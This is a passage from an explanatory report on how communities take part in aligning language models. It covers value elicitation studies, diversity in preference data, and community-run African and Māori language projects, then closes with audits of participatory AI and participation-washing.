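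The students produced six axes and the Indian group eleven, but the Indian group's list may be longer only because they had less time to edit it. Twelve of its members met online and lost time to technical problems, while six students met in person. Two of the group's axes, "specificity" and "completeness", both require a response to cover all the key aspects of a matter. Its members also disagreed about whether the discussion had helped them reach a consensus, and some blamed their own inflexibility.

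The pilot shows little more than that the process can run. Soni and colleagues didn't choose either group to represent a community, and men outnumbered women in both. Everyone was proficient in English and had some experience with language models, but they still needed a good deal of training. Early participants wrote labels such as "summary" and "conclusion", which describe the parts of a response rather than values, until the researchers revised the instructions. In *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*, the thesis in which CALMA began, Raman (2024) argues that unfamiliarity with AI limits what people can contribute. The time needed for training is a serious problem for a community project. The Indian civil-society organisations that Hamna and colleagues interviewed could spare only a few sessions of about an hour, which CALMA would probably use up before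 anyone had labelled very much.

Soni and colleagues also did not train a model. They suggest using the axes to write instructions for annotators or to build preference data, but nobody knows whether a model trained that way would suit either group better than one trained for helpfulness. The researchers had already decided that the model would be a history tutor, chosen the underlying models and written the tutor's instructions. In a full CBPR partnership, the community would first have a say in whether it wanted a history tutor.

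### Reacting to conversations that researchers chose

Google DeepMind's researchers kept more of these decisions to themselves. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. They define a community as people whose demographic, cultural or political ties give them a strong sense of shared identity. In practice, they recruited each focus group by one demographic trait and varied its members in other respects, such as age and place of residence.

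The researchers first asked four experts on hateful speech, one for each group, to list themes and examples. They then had a language model play both a hostile user and a chatbot, which produced hundreds of dialogues on each theme. They picked six to ten of these for each session. They avoided dialogues that were plainly harmless or grossly offensive, because they wanted borderline cases that people would argue about and didn't want to expose anyone to needless abuse.

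Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's responses were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again. In one dialogue, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says that after five years in industry the engineer is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant objected that this could discourage someone from higher education based on very little information.

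Two researchers turned comments like these into rules. For instance, when a participant complained that a response seemed judgmental and mean, the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgmental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different sessions, and experts checked the wording against what participants had said. The final list has 38 rules. Some apply to everyone, such as supporting factual claims with reliable sources and not assuming things about the user. Others came from one group, such as the Latino participants' rule against calling undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens".

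Bergman and colleagues compared this list with the rules that developers had published for three models: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, placing some in more than one. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the entries in the community list, 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the community entries and 30% to 73% of the developers'. Participants put more weight than the developers on admitting uncertainty. They never raised human rights as such, or the risk that AI might seek power, both of which appear in Claude's rules.

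The researchers removed the most harmful dialogues in advance and chose the rest to explore offensive speech about particular groups. People who spend 90 minutes on such dialogues will naturally ask for impartiality and may never have occasion to mention a power-seeking AI, so their responses don't show that these communities care less about harm or power-seeking AI than developers do. The researchers did ask participants in each group's first session what was missing, and used the answers to choose dialogues for the second. That was sensible, although the 2008 poll suggests that people who are given a list seldom go far beyond it.

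The differences between the four groups are even less certain. The women's largest category, consideration for the user, had only 4 of 21 entries. Bergman and colleagues describe their process as neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory, because participants didn't have to reach a consensus and didn't talk to the system, propose rules or control the study's materials. They didn't train a model on the rules, and they leave open whether community rules would reduce harm better than a developer's.

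Giving people complete freedom has a different problem, which is that they may struggle to be specific. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes communities that wrote their own principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's. People tended to begin with abstract values, such as fairness or respect, and found it much harder to say what these would look like in a response or where existing models fell short. Almost any developer would agree that its model should be respectful, so a principle like that may change very little.

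A few of the principles were much more specific. One community, people rebuilding their lives after long prison sentences, for whom standard advice is often risky, wanted the chatbot always to recommend a lawyer before contact with a parole officer. CIP now suggests starting with prompts that current models get wrong for the community. This would combine the best part of STELA, which gave people something definite to object to, with the best part of CALMA, which let them bring their own conversations.

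### Answers that nobody gets to choose

A community that picks its own conversations and criteria still has to choose among the responses it sees. Asking more people doesn't help much when an option is missing, as the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, illustrates. It gathered 40 million decisions from more than two million people. In each one, a car was about to kill somebody, and the visitor had to decide whether it should stay on course or swerve. The results seemed to show that people wanted cars to spare women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. But visitors couldn't choose to treat the potential victims equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran studies that included this option and concluded that the forced choice had produced the apparent preference for inequality. The website's creators replied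 that visitors could also set sliders, with a midpoint that stood for equal treatment. The 40 million forced choices can't settle whether people prefer equal treatment.

Preference data also depends on which answers are offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, a religious annotator can only pick the least unsuitable, and the data will record a preference for one secular response over another. The Bradley-Terry formula turns wins and losses into gaps between scores, but a religious response that never appeared has no wins or losses. The reward model will still score such a response if given one later, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of text.

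### How far models differ from people

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, wanted to know how often this happens. They first surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for ways to be more productive, and picked one of four responses to each. One was the ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Llama also generated the other three, which the researchers selected so that two took opposite positions on some question of values and one was balanced.

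Most of the prompts varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy and tolerance). Each person received an average score on each dimension.

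The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own way, and an AI judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of the human scores reached the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. People's scores varied widely within every country but looked similar from one country to the next, so a developer couldn't have predicted someone's preference well from their nationality.

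The 41% figure leaves out every case in which a person picked Llama's ordinary response, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked what models normally write. Americans picked the ordinary response 61% of the time, and people elsewhere did so less often, down to 35% in India. When the researchers put these choices back in, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, although many in each country remained on the survival side.

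The human scores are also noisy. About 14 of the 20 prompts each person saw concerned these two dimensions. If those prompts were evenly divided, an American who picked the ordinary response 61% of the time would have had only about three choices left on each dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would get a score with a standard deviation of about 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores average over many more prompts, so they would cluster more tightly even if models and people were in fact equally varied. The survey is good evidence that models lean one way, but it probably exaggerates how much more varied people are than models.

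### Generating different candidates on purpose

For preference data, the more important measurement is how often a set of four responses includes a traditional or survival-oriented one. Developers normally produce the set by running the model several times on the same prompt, with a temperature setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Zhang and colleagues found that this randomness, which developers usually hope will give annotators a real choice, mostly varied the wording. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets had a traditional response, and 30% had a survival-oriented one. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four responses began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

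If each response had the same independent chance of being traditional, 15% coverage from four responses would mean each had about a 4% chance. To include a traditional response 60% of the time, a developer would then need sets of 23 responses, which is more than any annotator will read for every prompt. The number actually needed is probably higher, because some prompts are much less likely than others to draw a traditional response.

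Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The model generates each response with the earlier ones in its context, so it can produce something different. GPT-4o still offered the procrastinating user a chat in one response, but the others proposed talking through the task, suggested trying it for five minutes, and said that life isn't all about productivity. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the request named neither. The models could evidently write such responses but didn't by default.

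The researchers then tested whether the wider choice made any difference to training. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and built three versions of the dataset, with candidates from one Llama model run repeatedly, from the 21 models that PRISM had originally used, or from one Llama model asked for diverse values. In each version, GPT-4o picked the response that best fitted a target value, and the researchers trained models on those picks by several methods. They had GPT-4o compare the trained model with the original, so that 50% means training had no effect. These are the results for DPO on the smaller of two Llama models:

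| Target value | One model, run repeatedly | 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Candidates from 21 models did little better than candidates from one, presumably because the models were so similar. Asking a single model for variety worked far better. The gains were smaller for some combinations of method and value, and the varied candidates did slightly worse in one case, when the researchers tried to steer the smaller model towards survival values by showing it ten examples instead of training it.

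The experiment shows that a model can learn a preference from varied candidates and fail to learn it from uniform ones. Because GPT-4o supplied both the training choices and the final scores, the experiment doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for varied candidates is weaker than their evidence against the usual method, because they tested only these two dimensions. The survey also used models from early 2025 or before, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may have different defaults. A community project could check a newer model's defaults cheaply by generating a few dozen sets of candidates and reading them before paying annotators.

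### Variety without control

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four responses in each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three were deliberately varied and one was Llama's ordinary response, and in later turns all four were varied. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the data show how opinion divides on a single question. PRISM can't show this because nearly everyone in it wrote their own prompts.

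Meta, which makes the Llama models, designed the project, and its staff decided what to ask and how to generate the answers. Despite the dataset's name, communities did not run the research, but participants had some influence early on. In an exploratory study with about 200 people from each country, they could write the response they would have liked and vote on other people's. Their answers led the researchers, who had already narrowed the options to four, to concentrate on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. An outside advisory group also reviewed the plans.

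Llama generated the English prompts that many people would answer, and translators put them into the other languages. The researchers told Llama to avoid subjects including emotional and physical health, politics, misinformation and human rights. Annotators could then raise subjects of their own, and the instructions encouraged them to discuss religion, family or politics, but those conversations differ from person to person. The dataset is therefore much better suited to showing how Indians disagree about travel plans or productivity than how they disagree about treating a cold.

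Practical requirements narrowed the range of annotators too. They had to read instructions and write their explanations in English. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff helped them by video call. The researchers eventually built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but had to give up on balancing them by education. In India, only about 15% of the annotators had no more than a secondary education, and in Bangalore people with less schooling preferred the locally usual treatments most often.

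Varied candidates would be just as useful to a community that did control the process, but a general request for diverse values can only bring out differences the model has learned. Such a request probably wouldn't have helped the woman whom a chatbot advised to lie under a tree, because the chatbot lacked information about where women could go. Community partners could name the differences that matter locally, such as whether a doctor tells the patient or the family first, and have the model write a response for each. They could also read every set of candidates before annotation, reject the ones that offer no real choice, and write the missing response themselves. Annotators could have a "none of these" button, with space to say what they wanted instead.

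None of these projects tested that whole arrangement, and it has a technical drawback. Responses that people write will differ in style from the model's own, and according to Lambert's textbook, training is more robust when the comparisons come from a closely related model. A reasonable compromise might be for community members to write a short outline of the missing answer, let the model phrase it, and then check that the result matches what they meant.

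## What community-run language projects have produced

A community that wants to write its own candidate responses needs members who are fluent in the local language and have some understanding of how models work. Many languages already have such groups, because speakers have spent years building translation and speech tools that companies had neglected. Very few have collected preference data, so most lessons from their work apply to fine-tuning only by analogy.

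### The missing roles in African translation

Masakhane, the network for African languages, began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), its main early study, examines why machine translation served African languages so badly. The study divides the work into roles. Content creators write in a language, translators translate their texts, and curators decide which texts go into a dataset. Language technologists train the models, and evaluators judge the results. Stakeholders, the people affected by the system, create the demand for everyone else's work. For English and French, people have long filled every role, and better models lead to more translated text, which leads to better models.

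For most African languages, some of the roles were empty or belonged to people who didn't speak the language. In May 2020, Igbo had 27 million speakers and 1,487 Wikipedia articles, while Luo had 4.2 million speakers and no articles. A curator who can't read a language won't notice that a dataset mixes spellings or pairs the wrong sentences, and an evaluator who can't read it has to trust an automatic score. Only five of the 2,695 affiliations at five major NLP conferences in 2018 were African.

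Masakhane tried to fill every role with people who spoke the languages or came from the countries concerned and, where that wasn't possible, to have people in different roles teach one another. Anyone could join without a degree or experience, and nobody had a fixed role. Someone who only wanted school materials in their own language could learn to train a translation model, using a ready-made program that ran free on Google's computers. Members met weekly by video, voted on the agendas, and published notes for anyone who couldn't attend. Researchers from abroad often taught the technology, while African members taught them about the languages.

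Masakhane also changed how authors get credit. The study's first author is "∀", the mathematical symbol for "for all", which represents the whole community. An earlier paper, *Masakhane* (Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020), lists the remaining names in random order "in rebellion against the status attributed to author order".

Masakhane grew from 144 participants in February 2020 to over 400 later that year, from at least 20 countries. Only 33 people contributed the 46 translation models that the study published as benchmarks, which cover more than 30 languages. Each contributor chose the languages they cared about most. In a voluntary survey with 37 respondents, 86.5% said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. People who had stopped participating were probably less likely to answer.

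### What speakers found when they checked the translations

Masakhane trained most of its translation models on JW300, a collection of religious texts that missionaries had translated into many African languages. Researchers normally score such models with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. Many of the models scored above 30 on religious text held out from training, which looks respectable.

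Eleven members then volunteered to check translations of other material, often with help from family and friends. In ten days they covered about 700 sentences in nine languages, from a COVID-19 survey and from TED talks. The study counts this as human evaluation for a third of its languages, though nine is nearer a quarter of the 34 for which it lists scores. The evaluators corrected each translation instead of grading it, and the researchers measured how much of the original survived. These are the BLEU scores:

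| Language | Training sentences | Religious text, automatic | COVID-19 survey, against corrections | TED talks, against corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Hausa (two evaluators on the survey) | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 and 26.6 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
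| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

The low scores are more informative than the high ones, because an evaluator who starts from the model's own sentence tends to keep some of its wording, which raises the model's score. The Dendi evaluator still kept almost nothing. Automatic scores on religious text were a poor predictor of this result, since the Dendi and Pidgin models scored about the same on that text and not far below the Shona model. The amount of training data better predicted how a model would do on new subjects.

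Igbo and Yoruba had nearly equal amounts of training data and similar automatic scores, yet on the COVID-19 survey the Yoruba translations needed about one edit for every eleven words and the Igbo translations needed nearly one per word. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to Igbo's many dialects. The training text and the model's output mixed them, and the evaluator had to settle on one. The Yoruba evaluator may also have been more forgiving. Only the Hausa survey had two evaluators for the same sentences, and their results agreed moderately (rank correlation 0.56).

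The study presents Masakhane as an experiment to test whether participatory research improves translation for neglected languages. But it has no comparison group, such as a laboratory that spent similar effort hiring translators. A laboratory could have trained most of the 46 models on JW300 without consulting any speakers. The better evidence for participation comes from work that outsiders would have struggled to do. Speakers found that the Dendi model was useless. A team in Nigeria translated its own undergraduate theses and religious stories into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to record phrases about their clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a technologist access public records buried in internal software.

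Masakhane's members weren't typical speakers of their languages. It recruited them through a machine-learning school, universities, Twitter and conference workshops, and most survey respondents were undergraduates. The study's named authors include employees of Google and Amazon. Many participants were therefore technologists who also spoke the languages, which made them well suited to building a translator. Their participation provides much less evidence about whether the same approach would reach a farmer who speaks only Dendi and has never used a chatbot.

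### Volunteers for a company's project

Aya was a larger project, led by the AI company Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI, which also provided the computing power (Cohere For AI, *About Aya*). Volunteers wrote example prompts and answers for fine-tuning. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries signed up, and that the project collected 204,114 examples in 65 languages over eight months. A companion paper, *Aya Model* (2024), puts the number of countries at 110. Volunteers wrote about 139,000 of the examples from scratch. The rest are corrections of existing examples, including machine translations and other volunteers' work.

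Volunteers had some influence over what went into the dataset, but no say over the starting model. Telugu speakers included as many poems in a traditional form called Sathakam as they could find, and others argued with the coordinators about what counts as a language rather than a dialect. The coordinators had planned for 101 languages, a list they took from an existing model called mT5. Wolof wasn't on the list, but its speakers contributed so much that the coordinators added it to the dataset. Yet *Aya Model* reports that the researchers had to leave Wolof out of the training, presumably because they were fine-tuning mT5, which didn't cover it.

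Cohere released Aya 101, a model that follows instructions in 101 languages. Few participatory projects have taken volunteers' work as far as a released model, but Aya's volunteers supplied example answers rather than comparisons between answers.

Contributions were very uneven. Malagasy had 14,597 examples and Kurdish had 79. The median language had 15 contributors, but one person produced all the Zulu examples and another produced all the Sindhi ones. In 12 languages, five people or fewer produced all the examples. About 68% of those who registered were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. Some of the unevenness came from outside events. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers, for example, started strongly but withdrew because of civil war.

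Nobody received a wage, but volunteers earned two points for a new example and up to three for a correction, and a public leaderboard showed their totals. The organisers also posted gifts to committed volunteers but couldn't get them to Somalia or Yemen, and shipping a T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294. Singh and colleagues write that people took part for the sake of community, identity and social justice. The coordinator for Malagasy, for instance, planned to use the data in voice apps for people who can't read.

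The points also affected what people wrote. Halfway through, the organisers added a quality score based on other volunteers' ratings and advised people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers then became longer. This was an improvement for many of Aya's languages, because existing datasets had mostly very short answers. The same incentive would be unhelpful in a preference project, because annotators already tend to favour long responses.

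### A broadcaster with its own speech technology

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to the Māori tribes of New Zealand's far north, took a different approach from either project. It had an audience and an archive long before it took up AI. In 2018 it gathered roughly 300 hours of recordings in about ten days by running a competition in which people read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language. It kept control of the recordings and trained its own speech recogniser, which could help transcribe its archive.

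Masakhane and Aya each built a community from volunteers. Te Hiku was already accountable to an existing community, so it has a stronger claim to make decisions on that community's behalf, such as what the recordings are used for. Reading aloud is also a much easier way to contribute than training a model or writing an essay-length answer, and it suits older speakers. However, because the speakers read prepared phrases, the 300 hours of recordings show how they pronounce the language but not what they would want a chatbot to tell them.

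### From open meetings to grant competitions

Masakhane's methods spread after 2020. In *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, Adelani (2022) describes working with its members on datasets for 21 African languages. Coordinators supervised the work in each language, and the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, provided money. The translation datasets had only 2,000 to 5,000 sentence pairs per language because human annotation is expensive. Adelani found that fine-tuning a large existing model on a small number of good translations was the most effective way to handle a new subject, in this case news.

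*The African Languages Lab* (2026) reports a similar result for a fine-tuned model with a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model matched or beat Google Translate in several languages, including Yoruba and Twi. In translation, then, a small community can get good results from a modest amount of data.

The network now has a professional arm, the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which aims to give a billion Africans useful AI tools by 2029. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) lists a grant of just under $5 million over 40 months to the foundation behind the Hub. Google.org is providing $3 million, according to Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally*.

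The Hub gives out much of its support through competitions. In January 2026 it invited proposals for speech data in 18 languages, for text, image and speech data in 40, and for tests of how models perform in everyday African settings. Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* (2026) lists eligible applicants as non-profits, social enterprises and research institutions with a presence in Africa. A larger scheme, LINGUA Africa, followed, with Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation as partners. It offered each project up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, iAfrica reported. In August, the organisers picked 26 projects from more than 800 applications, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026).

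Anyone could join the network by attending a video call, but only about 3% of applicants won this funding. The winners include the World Health Organization and a university in the United Arab Emirates, but most are African organisations. The money pays for work that volunteers could hardly have taken on. The projects listed in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* include a speech dataset on maternal health in five languages, school texts in the Ethiopian language Awngi and an open resource for Tanzanian Sign Language.

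None of the 26 project titles mentions people comparing model responses. Several projects, such as an AI tutor for community health workers in Rwanda, could generate comparisons later, but the funders have concentrated on earlier needs. *From Data to Impact*, an account of the Hub's strategy, likewise names speech recognition, text-to-speech and machine translation, plus guides for communities that want to collect data themselves. Other recent work has the same emphasis, such as African Next Voices (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025), which released a large collection of African-language speech in 2025 with money mainly from the Gates Foundation. This order makes sense because annotators can't usefully compare two responses from a model that barely works in their language.

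### Why preferences are harder than translations

Translations can be checked against the original text, and transcripts against the recording. When the Dendi evaluator rewrote nearly every sentence, anyone fluent in both languages could have confirmed that the model was at fault. No comparable check could settle whether a doctor should tell the patient or the family first.

The difference between judging language and judging values is one of degree, as the Igbo evaluation shows. The evaluator had to choose a dialect, and evaluators also had to discuss whether to borrow foreign words for technical terms such as "data". They often settled these questions by checking how news websites in the language wrote. That worked because most people will accept a newspaper's spelling even if they would have chosen another, though they are less likely to accept its view on religion or family.

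Relying on a few very active volunteers also becomes more serious. If one person writes a thousand correct Zulu sentences, a model can learn a good deal of Zulu from them. If the same person makes a thousand comparisons, the model learns what one Zulu speaker likes. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. When N people each give m answers, the answers are worth about as much as

N × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

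answers from separate people, where ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). Take Aya's median of 15 contributors, and suppose that each makes 100 comparisons between a blunt response and a gentle one, with ρ at 0.3. Those 1,500 comparisons are worth about 49 separate people's, which gives a margin of error of 14 percentage points even if the 15 are a random sample. Ten times as many comparisons from the same people would be worth about 50, so the margin would hardly move. Recruiting more people is the only real remedy.

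Aya's quality control would also need to change for a preference project. Volunteers gave one another's examples a thumbs up or down, and each contributor's average rating fed into their public score. This is a reasonable way to catch bad grammar, and it also caught some misunderstandings of the task. Those were common, and one person submitted thousands of examples in the wrong format. Rating preferences this way would reward people for agreeing with their raters and put pressure on anyone with a minority view. A preference project could keep peer review for checking language and whether contributors followed the instructions, but stop using it to rate their preferences.

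People may also not know what to ask for. Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021), in *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, point out that people with little experience of a technology may think a useful feature is impossible, or expect too much because they don't know how often such systems fail. Open questions about what they would value are hard to answer, while yes-or-no questions tend to produce too many yeses. Mukhija and colleagues recommend methods from economics in which people rate or choose between described products, such as a spell checker in their own language and a cheaper voice search in English. Discussing beforehand what is feasible also helps. They also warn that some speakers of a minority language would rather have tools in the majority language because it offers better job prospects, a preference that volunteers for a language project are especially unlikely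 to express.

The translators' habit of correcting text could carry over quite directly to fine-tuning. When somebody corrects a model's answer, the original and the correction form a pair that shows which version that person prefers, and DPO can train on such pairs. The correction also stays closer to the model's own style than an answer written from scratch. Masakhane's evaluators and Aya's volunteers both corrected text, and Aya released about 65,000 corrected examples. But many of those began as people's writing or as machine translations, and corrected answers were on average 25% longer than the originals, so a model trained on the pairs might mainly learn to write longer answers.

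### Who has collected comparisons

Large collections of comparisons have mostly been in English. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes, but 77% of its conversations were in English, and Chinese was the only other language above 2%. Speakers of most languages therefore had to use other people's preferences. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) found no preference data in Basque, so it trained a Basque model on a machine translation of almost 64,000 English examples that GPT-4 had judged.

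By June 2025, Basque speakers had supplied their own preferences. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a two-week event, open to any Basque speaker, in which about 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons. They averaged fewer than eight each, so the total depended far less on a few very active contributors than it did in Aya's smaller languages. Participants judged the quality of the Basque separately from the rest of the answer, because some models wrote it badly. If models handle a community's language poorly, the community should probably do the same, or its members may vote for whichever response is more grammatical. However, most participants had degrees, and researchers organised the event and used the votes to rank models.

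Other collections come from governments or research teams. The French government runs *compar:IA* (2026), a public website similar to Chatbot Arena, and publishes the data for anyone to use. The site had gathered 250,000 votes by February 2026, and about 89% of its data is in French. *IndoPref* (2025) contains comparisons of responses to 522 prompts that native speakers wrote in Indonesian. Both datasets have the right form for training, and speakers supplied the prompts and the judgments. But neither project let its contributors decide what the dataset is for.

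Grassroots projects that collect comparisons of model responses are rare, and none of the African or Māori projects described here has used such comparisons to build a finished chatbot. The closest volunteer effort is OpenAssistant, which Singh and colleagues cite as a predecessor of Aya. More than 13,500 people contributed to over 10,000 conversations, 42.8% of them in English. The volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations and ranked the replies, and the organisers trained models on the results. OpenAssistant showed that volunteers can supply every kind of data that RLHF needs. But its volunteers came from all over the internet to build a general-purpose assistant, so their rankings don't represent any particular community's view of how an assistant should behave.

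## How much say participants have, and who owns the data

The Basque speakers who compared chatbots' answers in 2025 decided which answer was better, but researchers decided what to do with their votes. A community could have a say in much more than that. For preference data, six decisions matter most, and a developer can share some of them while keeping the rest:

| Decision | If the developer only consults | If the community shares control |
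|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer is building a chatbot and asks what it should be like | The community can choose a different tool, or none |
| Questions | Annotators respond to material the developer prepared | Partners write or approve the prompts and candidate responses |
| Aggregation | The developer picks the rule | Partners help pick it, and decide what to do when people are divided |
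| Release | The developer announces the model | The model stays private until partners approve it |
| Reuse | The developer can train other models on the data | Each new use needs permission |
| Withdrawal | People can stop contributing | People can also have their past contributions removed |

Aya's volunteers could fill their dataset with traditional poems but had no say over the starting model. Placing the whole project on a single rung of Arnstein's ladder of participation would hide that difference.

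### What the audits found

*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) applied the ladder to recent research on participatory AI and found that most of the work informed or consulted people rather than forming partnerships with them or delegating control. Many papers described the process so vaguely that it was hard to tell how much power participants had. Ajmani and colleagues note that some of the researchers whose work was reviewed tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

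Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, give more detailed figures. They rated 80 papers on a scale of their own, which runs from consulting people, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. They rated a project's goals, scope, participants and methods separately, so a project could score high on one and low on another. Some of their counts were:

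| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input into the model itself, such as its objective | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |

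The zero is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues searched. They looked for papers about designing AI systems, and a community that turned AI down would rarely lead to such a paper. The search method is a weaker explanation for the other low figures. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, many of whom had wanted to give people more power but lacked the time, money or permission. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token exercise can harm the people involved or take the place of a better one.

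*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), the newest audit, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found participation in defining the problem in 85 of them, or 65%, while Delgado and colleagues' nearest figure is 10%. Most of the gap probably comes from how projects were selected. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which excludes much of what Delgado and colleagues counted, and 39 of the 131 were community-led. Mushkani warns against using the catalogue to estimate how common participation is. The searches were mainly in English and German, and about half the projects are in North America or Europe.

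The two audits' figures for the model are much closer to each other. Mushkani found participation in training in 16 projects (12%) and in model development in 9 (7%), close to Delgado and colleagues' 10%. Even among projects selected for giving people influence, few give them a say at the stage where preference data is used. Many commercial annotators contribute to that stage, but they would not meet Mushkani's definition because they don't influence any decisions.

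There is no agreed way to measure the quality of participation. Birhane and colleagues suggest looking at reciprocity, reflexivity, empowerment and duration: roughly, what participants get back, whether organisers examine their own position, what participants can do afterwards that they couldn't before, and how long the work lasts. Mushkani would require every project to document at least which stage people took part in, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced and how their input became a decision. The last two are probably the most useful, because an outsider can check them. STELA, for example, could report how participants' comments became a list of rules, but not any decision about a deployed model that participants had influenced.

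### Participation-washing and who profits

In 2022, Sloane and colleagues made the best-known case against participation-washing in AI. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), they concluded that current practice often exploits communities instead of empowering them. A developer can call annotation participatory because many people from many places did it, even though they were cheap labour and had no influence over the system.

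The number of people who take part in a project can be a poor guide to how much say they have. Birhane and colleagues report that more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked the roughly 14 million images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the current era of AI. This is far more people than any project described so far has involved in annotation, but they took part as workers.

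A public vote can also have little effect. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) discusses a project in which about 1,000 Americans contributed to principles for Anthropic's models. The public's principles overlapped little with Anthropic's own, yet Anthropic adopted only one of them in later models. Whether this was participation-washing depends on whether Anthropic had told participants that they were writing the model's constitution or only advising the company.

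Peter and Devlin place most recent preference datasets, including PRISM, at the consultative end of Delgado and colleagues' scale. They point out that annotators under pressure to meet strict quality requirements tend to give the answers they think the client wants. Annotators' lack of power can therefore make the data less usable as well as less legitimate. A developer who hires annotators from a community and can reject their work may collect their guesses about what the developer wants instead of the community's own preferences.

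The other common complaint is that participants do the work and others benefit. Birhane and colleagues quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate", starting with "I participate, you participate" and ending with "they profit". They want anyone who organises participation to ask who should benefit most. This is a practical problem for open language data. Anyone can download it, but a large company has the computers, engineers and customers to turn it into a product. Speakers could spend a year building a dataset and then pay a foreign company for the service it made possible.

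That outcome isn't always bad for the speakers. Many want companies to support their language, and a good commercial chatbot might be worth more to them than exclusive control of a dataset that nobody uses. The complaint is strongest when the company's product undercuts a local one, or when the community would have refused the use if asked.

### What people can change in a general-purpose model

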